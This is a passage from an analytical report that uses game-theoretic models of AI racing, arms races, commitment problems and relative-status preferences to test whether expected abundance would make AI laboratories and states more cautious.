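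If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' *enmity*. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, and winning is worth e more to it than losing. But it is also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance when

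safety = μ / (e × n),

where n is the number of teams. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.) For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5, so there is a 50 percent risk of disaster. If e falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety and the risk disappears.

Knowing more about each other makes these teams less safe. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, and a team that is barely ahead takes almost none. The risk of disaster is then 67 percent with e = 1 and 42 percent with e = 0.5.

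None of these results depends on the size of the prize. If the AI became a thousand times as valuable to winners and losers alike, each team would lose a thousand times as much in a disaster but also gain a thousand times as much by winning instead of losing, so no team would change its safety level. In this model, abundance can slow the race only by reducing enmity, the gap between winning and losing as a fraction of what a disaster would destroy.

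An agreement to share the winnings could narrow that gap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a *windfall clause* to the model, under which developers promise in advance to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise reduces the AI's value to all the developers by the same factor, which doesn't affect their behaviour. But it also reduces the effective enmity, because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins.

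For example, suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 each pledge half of the prize, and they consider the donation a fifth as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls to 0.56. When capabilities are public, the risk of disaster falls from 67 to 45 percent, and each team's expected payoff more than doubles because the AI is much more likely to work. Both teams would therefore want the clause if they could trust the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company this wealthy might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

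### Gan's model of competing laboratories

The economist Li Gan models the speed of the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In the model, several laboratories race from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. If it uses more, it finishes sooner, but there is less time for research on making the later, more dangerous systems safe.

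A laboratory's payoff is

U = exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B).

H is the danger that all the laboratories accumulate along the way, and exp(−H) is the chance that they avoid a catastrophe. T is the number of months the laboratory takes, and r is its discount rate. Π is a commercial prize that only one laboratory wins, p is this laboratory's chance of winning it, and B is what this laboratory keeps no matter who wins. A catastrophe destroys Π and B for everybody.

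A laboratory's chance of winning depends only on how much earlier or later it finishes than its rivals, just as only differences count in the contest with logistic shares. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by exp(κ), where κ (kappa) measures how much the market rewards being early. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

Suppose three laboratories are tied in a race for a prize worth 3B. Each has an expected stake of 2B (its B plus a third of the prize). Finishing a month earlier raises a laboratory's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of its stake. Receiving the payoff a month sooner adds another 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent.

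The laboratory compares this gain with the extra danger. But it controls only one of the three AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, so delaying alone reduces the danger by only a third as much as if all three delayed together. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the same delay by everyone would reduce the accumulated hazard by 3 × 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Gan calls this figure the laboratory's *hurdle*. With N laboratories, it is

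Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π / (Π + NB).

Here π is the contested part of the total value. If one rule sets the speed of every laboratory, a delay doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, and it reduces the danger from every system. The only downside is a longer wait for the money, so the hurdle drops to r, or 0.25 percent a month.

In Gan's main scenario, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, while under a common rule they take 69 months with a 6 percent risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and chooses κ so that the racing laboratories reproduce it. The 69 months and the 6 percent follow from those inputs and from assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, so none of the four figures is an estimate of what will happen. If Gan starts from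 a 25 percent risk instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent.

The laboratories race both because they compete for the prize and because each ignores some of the danger its own research adds. If the prize went to a random laboratory, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If the laboratories still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger it added, the risk would fall to 33 percent. Since either change alone would remove more than half the risk, it would be misleading to attribute a fixed share of it to the prize.

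### When a larger prize changes the race

Multiplying both Π and B by a thousand multiplies every payoff by a thousand, so each laboratory's best choice stays the same. It also leaves both π and the hurdle unchanged. A vast surplus therefore doesn't slow these laboratories if it increases everything they could win or keep in the same proportion.

But if B alone became ten times larger, because even the losers would have profitable businesses, the contested part of the total would fall from 50 to 9 percent, and the hurdle from 8.3 to about 2.1 percent a month. Gan's results for other hurdles imply that the risk of catastrophe would be between 12 and 33 percent. If the prize became ten times larger and B stayed the same, the hurdle would rise to about 14 percent a month. The laboratories would then put all the computing power they could into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe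 would be about 81 percent.

Adding competitors also raises the hurdle, from 5.0 percent with two laboratories to 10.6 percent with four. Publishing research would lower it. If every laboratory released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories release findings late and keep some private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

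These calculations treat Π and B as money. For a party with diminishing marginal utility, they should be utilities, with B as the utility of losing and Π as the difference in utility between winning and losing. To see whether a larger surplus makes that difference more or less important in the running example, we can suppose that a catastrophe kills everyone and has a utility of zero, and use Jones's estimate that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. Enmity (e), in Armstrong's sense, is the utility a party loses if its rival wins instead, divided by the utility it loses if a catastrophe happens instead of its win. When there are two parties, π equals e / (2 − e), so it rises with enmity.

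The table gives enmity for two outcomes. In the first, the winner takes 90 percent and the loser gets 10 percent. In the second, the loser keeps only its one unit and the winner takes the rest.

| Curvature (γ) | Loser gets a tenth, G = 1.5 | Loser gets a tenth, G = 1000 | Loser keeps one unit, G = 1.5 | Loser keeps one unit, G = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.997 |
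| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.0006 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

If the loser gets a tenth, a thousandfold surplus halves enmity between parties with logarithmic utility and almost eliminates it when γ is 2. These parties then have much less reason to race, as Drexler's argument predicts. But if the loser keeps only what it has today, a larger surplus increases enmity however curved the parties' utility is. In Armstrong's model, with two teams, logarithmic utility, μ at 0.2 and capabilities unknown, the thousandfold surplus lowers the risk of disaster from 68 to 39 percent if the loser gets a tenth, but raises it from 3 to 82 percent if the loser keeps only what it has today.

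With γ = 2, enmity is at most one seventh, even if the loser gets nothing new, because being alive with today's income already gives a party six sevenths of the highest possible utility. Such a party would take only a few risks to avoid being left behind.

Companies may be less cautious than this. One that maximizes the value of its shares is probably closest to the top row, since another billion dollars adds a billion to its value however rich it already is. For such a company, a larger surplus increases enmity even if the loser gets a tenth of the total. Guaranteeing the loser a larger fraction would help.

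### Profits already made and profits still to come

A firm's existing wealth can discourage it from taking risks even when the prospect of more wealth does not. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can stop advancing at any time and keep earning profits from the AI they already have. Only further advances risk a disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits.

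While the two firms are level, each compares the percentage the next advance would add to its profits, if its rival stood still, with the chance that the advance would cause a disaster. If the advance would increase all future profits by 3 percent and had a 2 percent chance of ending them, the firm would continue. If that chance were 4 percent, it would prefer to stop. The amount of profit again cancels out, because a firm that earns a thousand times as much has a thousand times as much to gain and to lose.

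Fudenberg and Koh model several kinds of competition. In one, each firm's profits grow exponentially with its level of AI technology, and its market share depends on how far ahead it is. The starting size of the market doesn't affect how far the firms go, but rivalry makes them go much further. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the technology level beyond which neither firm would continue is more than three times as high as it would be if the firms always shared the market equally.

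A larger market does make firms stop earlier when AI only reduces the cost of making an ordinary product. If customers already pay high prices, firms have comfortable margins, so cutting costs further raises their profits by a smaller percentage. With constant danger, raising Fudenberg and Koh's measure of market size from 3 to 5 lowers the maximum technology level from about 1.1 to 0.6. At a market size of 9, the firms don't start at all.

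In this last example, the firms are already rich when they decide whether to continue. A thousandfold surplus that depends on building better AI has the opposite effect, because nearly all of the profits are still to come and firms can expect a large percentage increase from each advance. Drexler's argument might apply better to companies that have become rich from AI than to companies that expect to, but the race will start before the surplus arrives.

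### When a state would rather pause

Countries might fear losing the race more than companies do, since a rival with much better AI could threaten their independence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. But a state that pauses is less likely to win against one that races.

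A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state suffers damage C in a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues let C exceed 1, so a catastrophe can be far worse than losing to the other state.

When two equally capable states are fairly certain what it takes to build the AI and the winner takes everything (W = 1), the formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each wants to match the other's choice, so the outcome depends on trust. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, and a pause becomes easier to sustain. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other still races to catch up.

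A larger surplus can make a pause harder, because C measures the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. If a safe win became twice as valuable while the loser still got nothing and the harm stayed the same, C would halve. Two states that could have trusted each other to pause at C = 2 would race at C = 1. The problem would shrink if the loser also became rich, because W would fall.

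The states' choices depend only on the ratio W / (1 + C), which is Armstrong's enmity in different units. Two equal states can sustain a pause if enmity is below about 0.39, and each will pause regardless of what the other does if enmity is below 0.10. If the loser gets a tenth, states with γ = 2 are certain to race at G = 1.5 but pause unconditionally at G = 1000, while the choices of states with logarithmic utility depend on trust at both values of G. If the loser is shut out, states with logarithmic utility pause almost unconditionally at G = 1.5 but are certain to race at G = 1000.

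Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people now see the loss of control as more dangerous. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that greater danger would stop a race that has already begun. Suppose A expects B to deploy an unsafe AI if A does not. A then faces the same possible catastrophe whether it deploys first or second, so the harm from the catastrophe cancels out of its decision, leaving only the advantage of being first. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't delay deployment, but it increases the number of situations in which rational competitors deploy even though everyone should expect to lose.

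Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that A's restraint wouldn't make the outcome any safer. In the models of Armstrong, Gan and Roussel, restraint by one party reduces the danger somewhat, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe does make that party more careful. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race starts, and both can hold back if the danger outweighs what a first mover would gain. Tan proposes either making whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the harm or giving the loser a share of the prize. If that share were large enough, neither party would have to deploy early just to avoid losing.

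### Cheating on an agreement

The prospect of abundance should do more to preserve an agreement than to stop a race already under way. Racing parties mostly compare winning with losing, while a party that has a secure agreement compares keeping it with trying to win everything. Drexler's argument depends on the second comparison.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove what a chip had computed, or refuse to run forbidden programs. They use a simple model to ask whether two powers would keep an agreement that such chips made possible. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. If one cheats, a race follows in which the winner gets U, while the loser gets 0, as does everyone in a catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay if

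U × (1 − P) × w < 1,

where P is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and w is the cheater's chance of winning if it doesn't. Aarne and Petrie suggest U = 1.5 and P = 10 percent. A party would then cheat only if it had at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If the chips revealed cheating quickly, the other side could respond before it fell far behind, and the cheater's chance would stay closer to one half.

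Whether a state would cheat depends directly on how fast its wants level off. Aarne and Petrie estimate that U would be between 2 and 10 if states valued resources linearly, and near 1 if they were mostly indifferent to having more than they do. They use 1.5 as a compromise. If winning means getting 90 percent of a thousandfold total instead of half, Jones's scale gives a U of 1.05 with logarithmic utility and 1.8 with linear utility. When P is 10 percent, a state with logarithmic utility would keep the agreement even if it were sure to win the race, while a state with linear utility would cheat if its chance of winning were above 62 percent.

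The paper apparently makes a small error in putting the risk above which nobody would cheat at 1/U, since the inequality gives 1 − 1/U. If U is 1.5, the correct threshold is one third, not two thirds, so agreements are somewhat more stable than the paper claims.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that they simplify by treating defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most states would rather lose to other people than have an AI destroy them, so this simplification makes cheating look less attractive than it is. If the loser got a tenth of the total, the state with linear utility would cheat once its chance of winning reached 57 percent, instead of 62 percent. The two powers also have to sign the agreement first, and a state that is far ahead may not want an equal division. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state behind could offer concessions, in which case its rival's lead would already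 have served as a fallback in the bargaining.

### Laboratories and governments in 2026

The heads of two leading laboratories have claimed that they would slow down if everyone else did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too, and he answered "I think so," as quoted by Fudenberg and Koh. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also said he would prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant it, their companies are in the situation where the outcome depends on trust.

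Competitors who all want a joint pause may still fail to achieve one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rational firms stop at a definite point if each can see immediately when the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, a firm that stops falls behind before its rival reacts, and both may keep racing until a disaster happens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. That secrecy could also make it harder for competitors to see that a rival had stopped.

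A laboratory that slowed down alone would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but not by much. When one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for everyone would bring. The laboratory that slowed down would also give up most of its chance at the prize.

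On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. According to Gan, it commits each company to internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model it therefore leaves the hurdle at 8.3 percent a month. If the audits led every laboratory to raise its spending on safety from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the laboratories would race harder, and the risk would fall to 54 percent. If a common rule also limited their speed, the risk would fall to 4 percent.

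The US government has shown little enthusiasm for international limits. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a February speech by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about American leadership in AI and the rejection of global governance.

People who call for restraint tend to cite danger. Roussel and colleagues mention a 2023 open letter that warned of a race to the bottom and asked for a six-month pause, and a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urges Presidents Trump and Xi to make a treaty because competition makes it more likely that people will lose control of AI. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) describes a richer future, with higher productivity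 and revived factories, but presents it as a reason to welcome AI. The windfall clause is closer to Drexler's reasoning, since a company loses little by promising to give away part of a fortune it doesn't expect to make.

The reason for restraint affects how long it is likely to last. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, the racing laboratories speed up, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the added safety. A laboratory that holds back only because AI is dangerous has a reason to go faster whenever AI becomes less dangerous, which a party that held back because it expected to have enough would not have.

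## When the prize includes control over later decisions

A party that doesn't invest in threats because it expects to have enough must also expect to keep what it gets. Most of the calculations so far assume that once A and B agree on an equal split, each gets its G units and keeps them. But the parties would probably sign an agreement before most of the wealth existed, and whoever was stronger when the wealth arrived could ignore the agreement.

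A share of goods is different from *control rights*, the power to decide how people later use resources, AI systems and force, including whether they keep earlier promises. A billionaire whose government can confiscate his fortune has a large share of goods but few control rights. Control rights are harder to divide than goods. Two parties can't both have the final say over the same army, and whichever party does can change everyone's share of the goods.

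### Why a dominant party can't bind itself

Political scientists call it a *commitment problem* when two parties would both prefer a deal to a fight, but one of them will later have a reason to break the deal and nobody can stop them. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how this can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other's strength and aims.

In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits year after year. Either can start a war, which destroys a fraction d of the benefits and gives the winner everything that is left. Suppose B knows that A's chance of winning a war will soon rise by Δ. A could try to prevent an attack by promising B a generous share in later years. But once A is stronger, it will insist on at least as much as it could win by fighting, so B won't believe a promise that leaves A with less. If both states are patient, B attacks now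 when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

The left side is what B gains by fighting before the shift instead of after it, and the right side is what the war destroys. If a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, B attacks when A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half, B never attacks. Multiplying all the benefits by a thousand doesn't change the condition, because d is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. Abundance makes this kind of war less likely only if it causes war to destroy a larger share of the benefits.

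*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions a well-known hypothesis of this kind about the First World War, that Germany feared Russia's growing power and Russia could not credibly promise not to expand its influence.

An agreement can also shift power itself. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states, A and B, dividing territory that is both valuable and a source of military strength. Each year, A proposes a new division, and B either accepts it or fights a war that eliminates one of them. A's chance of winning increases with the amount of territory it held the year before, so any territory B concedes this year weakens B next year.

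In Fearon's model, B gives in to A's first demand as long as small gains in territory bring only small gains in strength. Each year, A demands the most that B would give up rather than fight.

For example, suppose that a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. Suppose also that a war would cost B half of what the whole territory yields in a year, and that both states value next year's yield at 90 percent of this year's. Under Fearon's formula, A then takes another half a percentage point of the territory each year. If the two start with equal shares, A takes all of B's territory in 100 years without a war. If extra territory changed the odds twice as much, B would last about 36 years. If it changed them half as much, A's demands would stop at 60 percent and B would survive. Fearon calls it *offence dominance* when small gains change the odds a lot, and *defence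 dominance* when they change them little.

The more damaging a war would be, the more A can take each year. This complicates Drexler's argument, in which the parties keep the peace partly because they fear what a fight would destroy. That same fear could stop B from fighting every year until it has lost everything.

War becomes possible again in Fearon's model if strength jumps, as it might when a state captures a mountain pass. B then can't make a small concession and may prefer to fight while it still holds the pass. Powell shows that even a small jump can lead to war in this model if the states are patient enough.

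Computing power and advanced AI models resemble Fearon's territory because they produce wealth and also strengthen their owner in the next negotiation. In the thousandfold case, a tenth of the total gives B 200 units, but A then has nine times as much, and B might not keep its 200 units for long. A may want the extra share even if it has no use for the goods, because the share would make A harder to challenge.

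### How abundance raises the value of protection

Suppose B has agreed to an equal split but thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that A will honour it. If A breaks its promise, B is left with the one unit it has today. B could raise the chance to 95 percent by investing in, for example, a better army or its own AI programme. This investment is worth 0.15 × S to B, where S is the sure gain, which B now gets only if A honours the split. The table compares this with the value of the extra share. The comparison favours the extra share, because it assumes that B could get it for certain.

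| Curvature (γ) | Protection, G = 1.5 | Extra share, G = 1.5 | Protection, G = 1000 | Extra share, G = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.08 | 1.2 | 150 | 800 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.06 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0004 |

When the total grows by half, the extra share is worth several times as much as the protection, whatever the curvature of a party's utility. When it grows a thousandfold, the protection is worth more to the parties with logarithmic utility and γ = 2. The logarithmic party starts to value the protection more when the total has grown about 50-fold, and the party with γ = 2 when it has grown fourfold. For a party with linear utility, the extra share is always worth more.

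Suppose B cares equally about the present and the future. With γ = 2 and a thousandfold surplus, B would give up at most 0.04 percent of its present holdings for the extra share, but as much as 13 percent for the protection. With logarithmic utility, it would give up 44 percent for the extra share and 65 percent for the protection.

The earlier finding that abundance discourages arming when γ is above 1 assumed that B arms to win more. If B arms to keep its half, a larger surplus gives it more reason to arm at every value of γ. The curvature that makes B indifferent to gaining a second fortune does not make it indifferent to losing the first. Both motives can lead B to buy the same weapons.

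The size of the surplus matters less if a broken promise would leave B much worse off than it is today. If A would take nine tenths of B's present unit as well, the protection is worth 1.40 to a party with γ = 2 when the total grows by half, and 1.50 when it grows a thousandfold. A larger surplus therefore adds little to the reason a country that fears conquest already has to defend itself.

A has the same fear, even when it is the stronger party. Suppose A has γ = 2 and a thousandfold surplus, and disarming B would raise A's chance of keeping its own half from 95 to 99 percent. That increase would be worth about 90 times as much to A as the extra share. Powell describes a related reason for war, which is that deterring a rival forever can cost more than trying once to eliminate it. So A might break its promise to B even if it wanted none of B's goods.

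### When one side's protection endangers the other

Fear of this kind can set off the security dilemma. Suppose each party can spend a tenth of its present holdings on arms that raise its chance of keeping its own half by 15 percentage points and lower the other party's chance by the same amount. Each has an 80 percent chance if neither arms. If both arm, their chances are still 80 percent, but each has spent a tenth of its holdings.

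When the total grows by half, neither party arms, because arming lowers utility by about 0.11 and the protection is worth only 0.05 or 0.06. When the total grows a thousandfold, the protection is worth 0.15 with γ = 2 and 1.04 with logarithmic utility, so each party arms whatever the other does. In this example, abundance starts an arms race even though neither party wants more than an equal split.

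The result changes if B's defences don't threaten A. Each party would then spend a tenth of its holdings and be 95 percent safe, which is worthwhile in the thousandfold case. Jervis argued in his 1978 article that the dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

AI looks unpromising on the second count. Unlike a fortress, which can't be used to attack, a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems can help its owner repair its own systems or break into someone else's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each might believe that it would win a war.

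### Decisive advantage and sabotage

The most extreme shift in power would come from a *decisive strategic advantage*, which would let one state get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine how AI far beyond human ability might provide one, either by locating a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers or by creating a missile defence that stops any retaliation. They call the result a "strategic monopoly", in which the winner decides its rivals' fate. They think states compete for it to protect themselves rather than to dominate, and abundance strengthens that motive.

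They expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to such a monopoly, first by cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

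Whether abundance encourages sabotage depends on what the sabotage would destroy. Suppose it would stop advanced AI altogether, leaving each party with the one unit it has today. If B lets A's project continue, B gets half of the enlarged total if A keeps its promise and a tenth of a unit if A doesn't. With logarithmic utility, B needs to be 85 percent sure of A's promise when the total would grow by half, but only 25 percent sure when it would grow a thousandfold. A broken promise would leave B further short of its promised half in the second case, but sabotage would also forfeit far more, so the prospect of abundance discourages it. The effect is much weaker with γ = 2, where the figure falls only from 96 to 90 percent, because no amount of wealth would compensate B for more than a 10 percent risk of being left with a tenth of a unit.

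Sabotage might instead only slow A down, so that B could catch up and both could enjoy the surplus a few years later. It would then act like the protection in the table, and a larger surplus would make it more attractive. This probably describes a cyberattack that spoils a few months of training, but not a war over the factories that make AI chips.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that nuclear-armed states would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over work that appears harmless. The paper also cites a 2025 essay in which Fearon expected countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. But according to the paper, leaders might still risk war if a rival's AI were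 clearly improving itself at great speed, just as the United States risked war in the Cuban missile crisis. A mistaken fear of a first strike could also make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis.

A group could also seize control within a country. Citizens have a fallback against their own government because it needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in the police and army, and they can refuse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or wider elites. It could then keep more of the nation's output for itself. A constitution that promised every citizen an equal share of the surplus would be like A's promise to B, except that most citizens can't build a rival AI programme.

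### Promises that technology could enforce

If the problem is that A can't bind itself, the obvious remedy is to find a way it can. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They find that most of the usual methods work poorly.

Spending money to demonstrate good intentions doesn't help much, because an aggressive state would gladly pay too. It has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, since it plans to exploit its advantage later. Staking a reputation on a promise works better, but a state that no longer needed other countries might not care what they thought of it. Governments and their aims also change, so even an honest promise is little evidence of who will be in charge later.

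Patell and Guest also discuss *escrow*, in which a state hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its word. They observe that rapid growth could make sums that are enormous today look trivial later. In the running example, if A can break its promise and take 90 percent of the total, it gains 0.8G units, so it has to forfeit at least that much for the promise to be worth keeping. At G = 1000, that is 800 units, or 400 times everything the two parties own today. Even if A put its entire present unit in escrow, it would gain by cheating once G was above 1.25. Curvature doesn't change this, because any party prefers more units to fewer.

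The curvature of A's utility function matters a great deal when the penalties aren't losses of goods. With γ = 2, the 800 units are worth as little to A as 0.04 percent of what it owns today, so a slight reluctance to break its word, or a few resignations in its government, could stop it. With logarithmic utility, they are worth as much to A as 44 percent of what it owns. Drexler's argument therefore gives B a good reason to trust an A whose wants level off quickly and that doesn't fear B. But B has to know that A is like this, and it can't rely on A's word, because an aggressive A would make the same claim.

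More ambitiously, A could make itself unable to break the promise. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty, and chips that enforce such limits. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. An adversary would also have to confirm that the known systems had these limits and that there were no secret systems without them. Even then, a harmless-looking system might help invent a weapon that worked without AI, or help build a successor with no limits.

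Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where B is uncertain. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A would abuse a decisive advantage. If A were sure to get one, the risk to B's share would be 20 percent. But if B also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that A would get it if it were, the risk falls to 5 percent. A then has to do much less to reassure B. A's promise may also not have to last forever, since B might catch up.

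Present institutions can't solve this commitment problem, but future AI might. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so that parties would no longer need to trust each other. This would solve the problem if A and B could sign such a contract before either was dominant. But the party that first had an AI able to write and enforce these contracts might already be dominant, and would then have less reason to sign one.

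The same technology could also enforce threats. Forethought worries that a party could extort concessions by binding itself to do something its victim would hate, and doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that some commitments are believable only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI. A driver in the game of Chicken does something similar by throwing away the steering wheel, which shows the other driver that he can't swerve.

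*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that the United States and China might still race towards superintelligence for economic reasons, even if each had credibly promised not to seek a decisive advantage over the other.

### Drexler's defensive stability

Drexler's answer is to rely less on promises. If *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* is right about stable defence, B doesn't have to trust A, because A couldn't take B's half even if it wanted to.

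Fearon's model gives this idea some support. Under defence dominance, almost any starting division of territory leads to a stable one in which both states survive, and a state that starts with much less than half gets some of it back. This doesn't depend on promises, because the smaller state can always fight and would be hard to defeat. But the defence has to be very strong. In the example where A's demands stopped at 60 percent, a state with hardly any territory would still have a one in four chance of winning a war against a rival that held nearly everything.

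Whether AI will favour defence this much is unclear. Abundant resources should help a defender that can turn them into shelters, spare power stations and stockpiles of medicine. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes concerns that AI could favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. Defences also have to be in place before the attack. If A's abilities jump while B is still building its defences, B is in the same position as the state about to lose its mountain pass.

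B could also try to slow the shift in power. A could give up part of its lead now, rather than just promise to behave well later, by sharing computing power or delaying its most capable systems until B's defences were ready. B can observe such a concession today, so it needs less faith in A's future intentions. A would be less secure than it could have been, but it might accept this if it feared sabotage more than having an equal.

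### Whether power has diminishing value

Perhaps few people would want to dominate others once they were rich and safe. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that typical individuals have "fairly rapidly diminishing marginal utility in power". They suggest that most people would much rather have certain power over their own life than a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of no power at all. Both options offer the same amount of power on average, so preferring the first implies that power over one's own life matters more, on average, than power over each of the other nine.

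This seems right about most people, but the example depends on what they could lose. Someone who turns down the gamble wants above all to keep control of their own life, and would presumably give up a good deal to protect it. The example is also weak evidence about people who are already secure. A president who can't lose control of his own life might still want to govern two countries instead of one.

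Leaders aren't typical individuals either. Suppose 5 percent of people value power almost linearly, and that they are ten times as likely as anyone else to seek and win a senior post. They would hold 34 percent of those posts. If a second contest of the same kind filled the top posts, they would hold 84 percent of them. A trait that is rare in a population can therefore be common among its rulers, although these numbers are invented, and voters and colleagues may screen out the most power-hungry candidates. Power might also change the people who hold it. Patell and Guest note that adversaries may expect American aims to become more aggressive as the United States gets closer to dominance.

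Bostrom and colleagues use their claim to argue for arrangements that spread power widely, so that individuals keep a decent degree of control over their own lives. They don't use it to predict that leaders will be modest. If most people value power as they suggest, such arrangements should be popular. Whether leaders would have to accept them depends on how much those leaders still needed the public, and automated security could reduce that need.

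## When the parties care about relative position

So far, this report has assumed that A judges a division by what it would hold and how safely it would hold it. A may also want to have more than B, and growth can't put both of them ahead.

Party A might value a higher rank for its own sake, as people value winning a race that has no prize. Or it might want to stay ahead because a richer neighbour can afford a bigger army. Drexler's stable defences would remove only the second motive.

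### When a rival's gains count as losses

A simple way to add relative position to the running example is to let A's utility be

ln(own holdings) − θ × ln(rival's holdings),

where θ (theta) measures how much A minds B's wealth. At θ = 0, A ignores B, as in the earlier logarithmic examples. At θ = 1, A cares only about the ratio between them.

An equal split of the enlarged total now gives A a sure gain of (1 − θ) × ln G, because B's growth offsets part of the value A gets from its own growth. The extra share is worth 0.59 + 1.61θ to A. The 0.59 is the value of A's larger holdings, as before, and the 1.61θ is the value to A of cutting B's holdings to a fifth of what they would have been. The table gives A's break-even risk, assuming a failed attempt returns both parties to one unit.

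| θ | G = 1.5 | G = 10 | G = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 20% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 55% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 90% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At θ = 0.5, the total would have to grow more than a hundred trillionfold before A became as cautious as a party with θ = 0 is at G = 1000. At θ = 0.9, a thousandfold rise for both parties is worth no more to A than doubling its own holdings while B's stay the same. At θ = 1, shared growth is worth nothing, and whatever one party gains from a division the other loses. A would then accept any risk short of certain failure, because having one unit each is as good to A as having a thousand each.

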